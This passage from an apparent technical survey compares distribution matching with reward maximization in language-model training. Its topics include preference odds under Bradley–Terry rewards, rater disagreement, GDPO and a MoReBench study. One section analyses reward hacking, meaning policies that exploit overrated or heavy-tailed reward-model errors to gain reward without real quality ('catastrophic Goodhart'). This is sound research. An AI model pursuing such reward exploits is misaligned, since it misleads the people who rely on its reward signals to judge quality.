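A divergence of 0.006 would result if about 2% of answers were in the excluded languages and the rest were evenly divided. A divergence of 0.095 would result if about 25% were in the excluded languages. Reverse KL fitted best in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, whereas forward KL had been best on the short answers. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't isolate the reason. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points, at least partly because answers moved into languages in which the model is weaker.

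The calibration score pools 800 answers to 200 problems. A model that always answered a given problem in the same language could therefore score perfectly, as long as the languages matched the target proportions across all the problems. The training reward discourages this behavior because it compares answers to the same problem, but pooling the answers would hide it.

In some runs, a requested language fell below 2% of answers. At 2%, a language is missing from 72% of groups of 16 answers, so most updates can't reinforce it. When it appears, its measured frequency in the group is at least 1/16, so the reward understates the shortage. If all the answers in a group are in one language, subtracting the group average in GRPO cancels the distribution reward.

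The medians in the table don't show such runs. A model that dropped one of the three requested languages and split its answers evenly between the other two would have a divergence of 0.13. If one run in three did this, the mean would be roughly 0.05. On GSM8K with the uneven target, 5 of the 20 settings have means between 0.045 and 0.053, so complete or nearly complete loss of a language may not be unusual.

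### Finding responses and balancing them

Kulkarni and colleagues' original model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages. Reinforcement learning then only had to adjust each language's share, as in the random-number task of Hu and colleagues, where the model could already write the valid numbers. When a language nearly disappears, the model has to find it again, and training stalls for the same reason as on PosteriorBench's rarest tasks. An evenly split target does not prevent this by itself, as the 1-or-2 experiment showed.

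Filtering works better when hits are rare because it always samples from the original model, which produces them at a low but constant rate. A GFlowNet can reuse stored hits, but it must first find one or be given one. PosteriorBench gave the GFlowNet no initial examples, so it did not test how much a few would help.

A graded reward can also make the search easier, because it distinguishes outputs that nearly succeed from those that are far off. Zhao and colleagues trained small models toward toxic stories and one-star reviews, using a classifier's probability as the reward. Distributional policy gradient reached a forward KL of 1.12 on the stories and 0.57 on the reviews, compared with 1.32 and 0.87 for PPO. Its forward KL on PosteriorBench was much higher, at 36.4, though the models and tasks were different.

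The difficulty of finding hits only partly explains the poor match. The original model uses an em dash once in 40 responses to the prompt in the table, yet the GFlowNet's forward KL there is still 2.0. A target over whole texts sets the probability of every wording, while MaD-RL's target sets only five numbers. MaD-RL's good calibration therefore doesn't show that the solutions within one language keep their original variety.

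### Targets that nobody can compute

PosteriorBench's approach should also work with a checker that passes or fails each answer, if the reference model passes often enough for brute-force sampling. Longer answers would be harder to match closely, because KL adds up over tokens. Xun and colleagues tried two behaviors that a language model had to judge, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and every method they tested did worse than on the main benchmark. They didn't test the training methods on larger models.

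When the reward is learned, it is usually infeasible to draw exact samples from the target. Rejection sampling requires knowing the highest possible reward, and if typical responses score 2 points below it, the method accepts about one in 500 million at β = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues can bound log Z from below by sampling, but their upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target. Reverse KL is the sum of log Z and other terms, so a lower bound on log Z gives only a lower bound on reverse KL, which can reveal a poor match but can't confirm a good one.

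A check that takes less compute is to measure how much log P(y) − log π(y) varies across responses to one prompt, where P is again the unnormalized target, as in the group-average version of trajectory balance. If the difference varies widely, the policy π does not match the target. The check covers only the responses tested, so these should include some from the reference model and from other trained models, which may produce responses that the policy no longer does.

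## What changes when the reward is a learned model of human preference?

With a checker, a reward of 1 means that the response passed. A reward model's score has no such fixed meaning, because the model is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and it measures how strongly people prefer one response to the other. This gives the temperature β a concrete interpretation, but it also brings the reward model's errors into the target distribution.

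### Reward differences as odds

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives

log odds of choosing y₁ = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 of 100 people prefer a reply that suggests coffee to one that suggests tea, the best-fitting difference between the two replies' scores is log(60/40), or 0.405.

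Putting the difference into the earlier formula for the odds between two responses gives

target odds = reference odds · (preference odds)^(1/β).

The table shows how many times as often the target produces the preferred response if the reference model finds both equally likely.

| Preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 55 |
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 | 58 | 3,300 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
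| 80 to 20 | 4 | 1 million | 10¹² | 10⁶⁰ |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* derives the same power law and puts the usual β for preference training between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, the target gives nearly all the probability to the response that a modest majority prefers. With no penalty (β = 0), even the smallest majority is enough to give its preferred response all the probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny shift in opinion can then flip the output completely. A positive β removes this jump. At β = 0.1, a 51-to-49 preference gives the favorite 60% of the probability.

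### Should a model sample at preference odds?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue for preference matching, in which a model produces responses at the odds in the β = 1 column. For example, a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Xiao, Li and colleagues require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. If 20% of raters choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matches them is wrong 20% of the time, whereas a low β works like a majority vote.

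KL-regularized reward maximization reaches this goal only if β is 1 and the reference model assigns all responses the same probability. The second condition is far from true for whole texts. When Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, one of them usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. Length may be part of the reason. If each extra token has a probability of 0.5, a response that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely, which far outweighs a 60-to-40 preference.

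They therefore replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, which removes the reference model from the target. As in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the text became unnatural. Its perplexity under OPT-1.3B, which is higher for less natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 when they used a KL penalty. Their final version uses the entropy bonus only for responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

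The test compared the policy's odds on pairs of responses with the reward model's odds. The KL divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Neither result is close to a match, since a policy that always produced the same one of two equally preferred responses would have a divergence of 0.69. The new method's outputs also typically had lower entropy than those from ordinary training.

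*Diverse Preference Learning* proposes Soft Preference Learning, which keeps the reference model but weakens its influence with the entropy bonus η described earlier. When β + η = 1, the reward contributes exactly the preference odds. If β is also 0.1, reference odds of 99 to 1 shrink to 1.6 to 1. In practice, the method worked best with a smaller bonus. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and has the same ideal solution as KL-regularized training. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher sampling temperature by 4%. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

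As under MARA's target, an opinion that the model can phrase in more ways also gets more probability, even if people are evenly divided.

### When raters disagree

*Diverse Preference Learning* suggests that rater error may explain why a smaller bonus worked better. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of its training datasets. If much of that disagreement is random error, favoring the majority's choice removes noise.

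*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in two other datasets. Raters had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, and over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In such cases, a low β suppresses real differences in taste.

Those differences may already be missing from the reward model. Developers often reduce several raters' choices to a majority vote before training, so a 3-to-2 split looks the same as a unanimous choice. Even reward models trained on every individual choice scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. If raters split evenly but the reward model predicts a 70-to-30 split, the target at β = 0.1 favors one response by about 4,800 to 1.

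Kim and colleagues prove that the size of each group of raters also can't generally be inferred from pairwise choices. Suppose half of a population ranks coffee first, tea second and water third, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half ranks tea first, coffee second and water third, and the other half has the reverse order. Tea is nobody's first choice in the first population but is the first choice of half the second, yet a Bradley–Terry model gives all three drinks equal rewards in both. With equal reference probabilities, the target distribution then gives each drink a probability of one third at every β. Matching preference odds therefore doesn't necessarily give each group's favorite a probability proportional to the group's size.

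A rival goal from voting theory is to always give the response that a majority prefers to each alternative, if such a response exists. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a policy to win pairwise comparisons against an opposing policy can achieve this, but can't in general match preference odds. The better goal depends on the use. A single recommendation should probably follow the majority, while a model that simulates a survey should reproduce the proportions.

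### Overrated responses

If a reward model overrates a response, the error multiplies that response's weight in the target distribution by exp(error/β). In the four-response example, D has a true quality of 0.2. The table shows D's share when the reward model scores it correctly and when it scores it too high.

| Score given to D | Pure maximizer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
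| 0.2 | 0 | 2.3% | 0.002% | almost 0 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 8.1% | 89.7% | almost 100% |

A positive β limits the damage only when D's lead over the good responses is small compared with β. KL-regularized reward maximization gives D the same shares at the same β, so the ideal solution doesn't explain the protection against a flawed reward that Hu and colleagues attributed to distribution matching.

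Part of the increase in measured reward can still be a real improvement in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the exponential weighting raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. If their variances are equal, half of the increase comes from better quality at every temperature β.

### Heavy-tailed errors

This reassuring result depends on extreme errors being very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger. They prove that if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

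Suppose a response from the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A policy can copy the reference model, except that it produces responses scoring above 1,000 once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a billion. This raises the average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Producing responses that score above a million once in a million attempts gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003. True quality hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 1 in both cases.

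The problem is worse for reward matching. The normalizer Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and for heavy-tailed rewards this average is infinite at every β, so there is no target distribution to match. Filtering doesn't avoid the problem either. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stronger assumptions, that keeping only responses above an ever higher threshold eventually yields no improvement in quality.

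A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so Z is finite, but a few rare responses can still dominate it. A response with reference probability q outweighs all ordinary responses together once its reward exceeds theirs by more than β · log(1/q). For a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, that gap is 69 points at β = 1 but only 6.9 at β = 0.1. Training is unlikely to sample such a response, which protects both approaches in practice. A replay buffer that favors high rewards weakens this protection, because it would keep an overrated response once training sampled one.

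The available measurements suggest that current reward models are safer than this worst case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama-2-7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best one scored only 1.9 points above the average response, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. That string could have a noticeable probability under the target distribution only at β below about 0.0014.

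Even light-tailed errors can be harmful if they depend on the quality of the response. For example, if the reward model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, the highest scores go to mediocre responses that it overrates. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why other researchers have seen quality fall as training raises the reward.

Bounded rewards prevent the catastrophic case, and a checker's reward is already bounded because it is always 1 or 0. But clipping a reward can introduce other errors. If a stock-trading model were trained on clipped profits, the size of a gain or loss beyond the clipping limits would not affect its reward.

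### GDPO: a GFlowNet loss on stored preferences

DPO solves the target formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The last term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy directly to people's choices. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that this implied reward is unreliable for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

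*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) applies a GFlowNet loss called detailed balance to the same kind of data. This loss compares the flow through each prefix with the flow through the prefix one token longer. The target combines the reference model's token probabilities, a term that helps the model stop in sensible places, and a final term for whether the rater preferred the response. Training uses both responses in every stored pair and generates no new ones. The final term treats each recorded choice as certain, so GDPO isn't designed to reproduce preference odds.

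The experiments used OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 170,000 dialogue comparisons and 90,000 summary comparisons. The table shows the diversity of dialogue responses, measured by embedding distance, at three sampling temperatures. CPO trains on preference pairs without a reference model.

| Method | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
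| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.4 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 75 |
| PPO | 38.1 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 80 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 176 |
| CPO | 41.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 278 |
| GDPO | 42.4 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 69 |

GDPO nearly doubled DPO's diversity at a temperature of 1.0. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.5 increased its diversity only to 50.8 and cut its win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 51.8% to 20.6%. GDPO's win rate was 43.7%, but the standard error was 9 points, so the comparison with standard DPO is inconclusive. GDPO did poorly on summaries, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the task's need for consistency.

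GDPO's lead over CPO shrinks from 13 points to about 1 when the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.8, so much of its extra variety seems to come from tokens that the model gives fairly low probability. PPO, the one method in the table that maximized reward on its own samples, scored only 3 points lower than supervised fine-tuning. PPO and DPO both used β = 0.1, but PPO's reward passed through a function that kept it between 0 and 1, which limits how peaked its target distribution can be.

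### A test on moral dilemmas

Moral questions often have several defensible answers, so they seem well suited to distribution matching. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with human-written scoring criteria. The Public part contains everyday dilemmas, and the Theory part requires reasoning within a given ethical framework, such as utilitarianism.

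The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that a response met, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, so it ranged from −1 to 1. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these rewards have a meaningful zero, and their differences aren't log odds. To keep costs down, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. Its verdicts matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on Public and 69% on Theory.

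The table compares FlowRL with four reward maximizers by their average scores over eight responses. One of the four, DAPO, refines GRPO by changing the clipping and the choice of training samples.

| Method | Public, Qwen2.5-7B | Public, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
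| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO scores highest in every column, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such tasks don't inherently need methods that preserve diversity. But FlowRL beats PPO and GRPO in every column, so DAPO's lead over GRPO, which also maximizes reward, is larger than its lead over FlowRL. Details of the training algorithm therefore matter at least as much as the choice between sampling in proportion to reward and maximizing it. A version of FlowRL with DAPO's refinements would be a fairer comparison.

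To explain the result, they mapped 500 high-reward responses to each of several questions, placing responses with similar meanings close together. In the six cases they show, good answers to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while good answers to moral dilemmas gathered around one. They argue that when the best answers are this similar, FlowRL wastes effort on lower-reward regions. But the map includes only responses that some model wrote, so it can't rule out good answers of other kinds.

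Their case study fits this explanation. In it, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in exchange for career opportunities. FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++ each gave two responses. All six described the situation, listed pros and cons, and recommended an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand. FlowRL's two answers were no more varied than the others. This is little evidence about distribution matching in general, because FlowRL divides by length, which makes it behave almost like a reward maximizer.

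The main scores average the quality of individual responses, so they don't measure variety. The study is therefore evidence about quality, and it shows that an open-ended task doesn't automatically favor matching.

Other results with learned rewards are mixed. The forward-KL version of MARA beat GRPO on open-ended chat prompts, while Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony only equaled PPO on summaries. Matching can produce varied answers only if the reward gives different answers similar scores. Criteria that list every consideration in a dilemma favor responses that mention every consideration, and at a low temperature the target distribution concentrates on those responses, even if people would accept many others.
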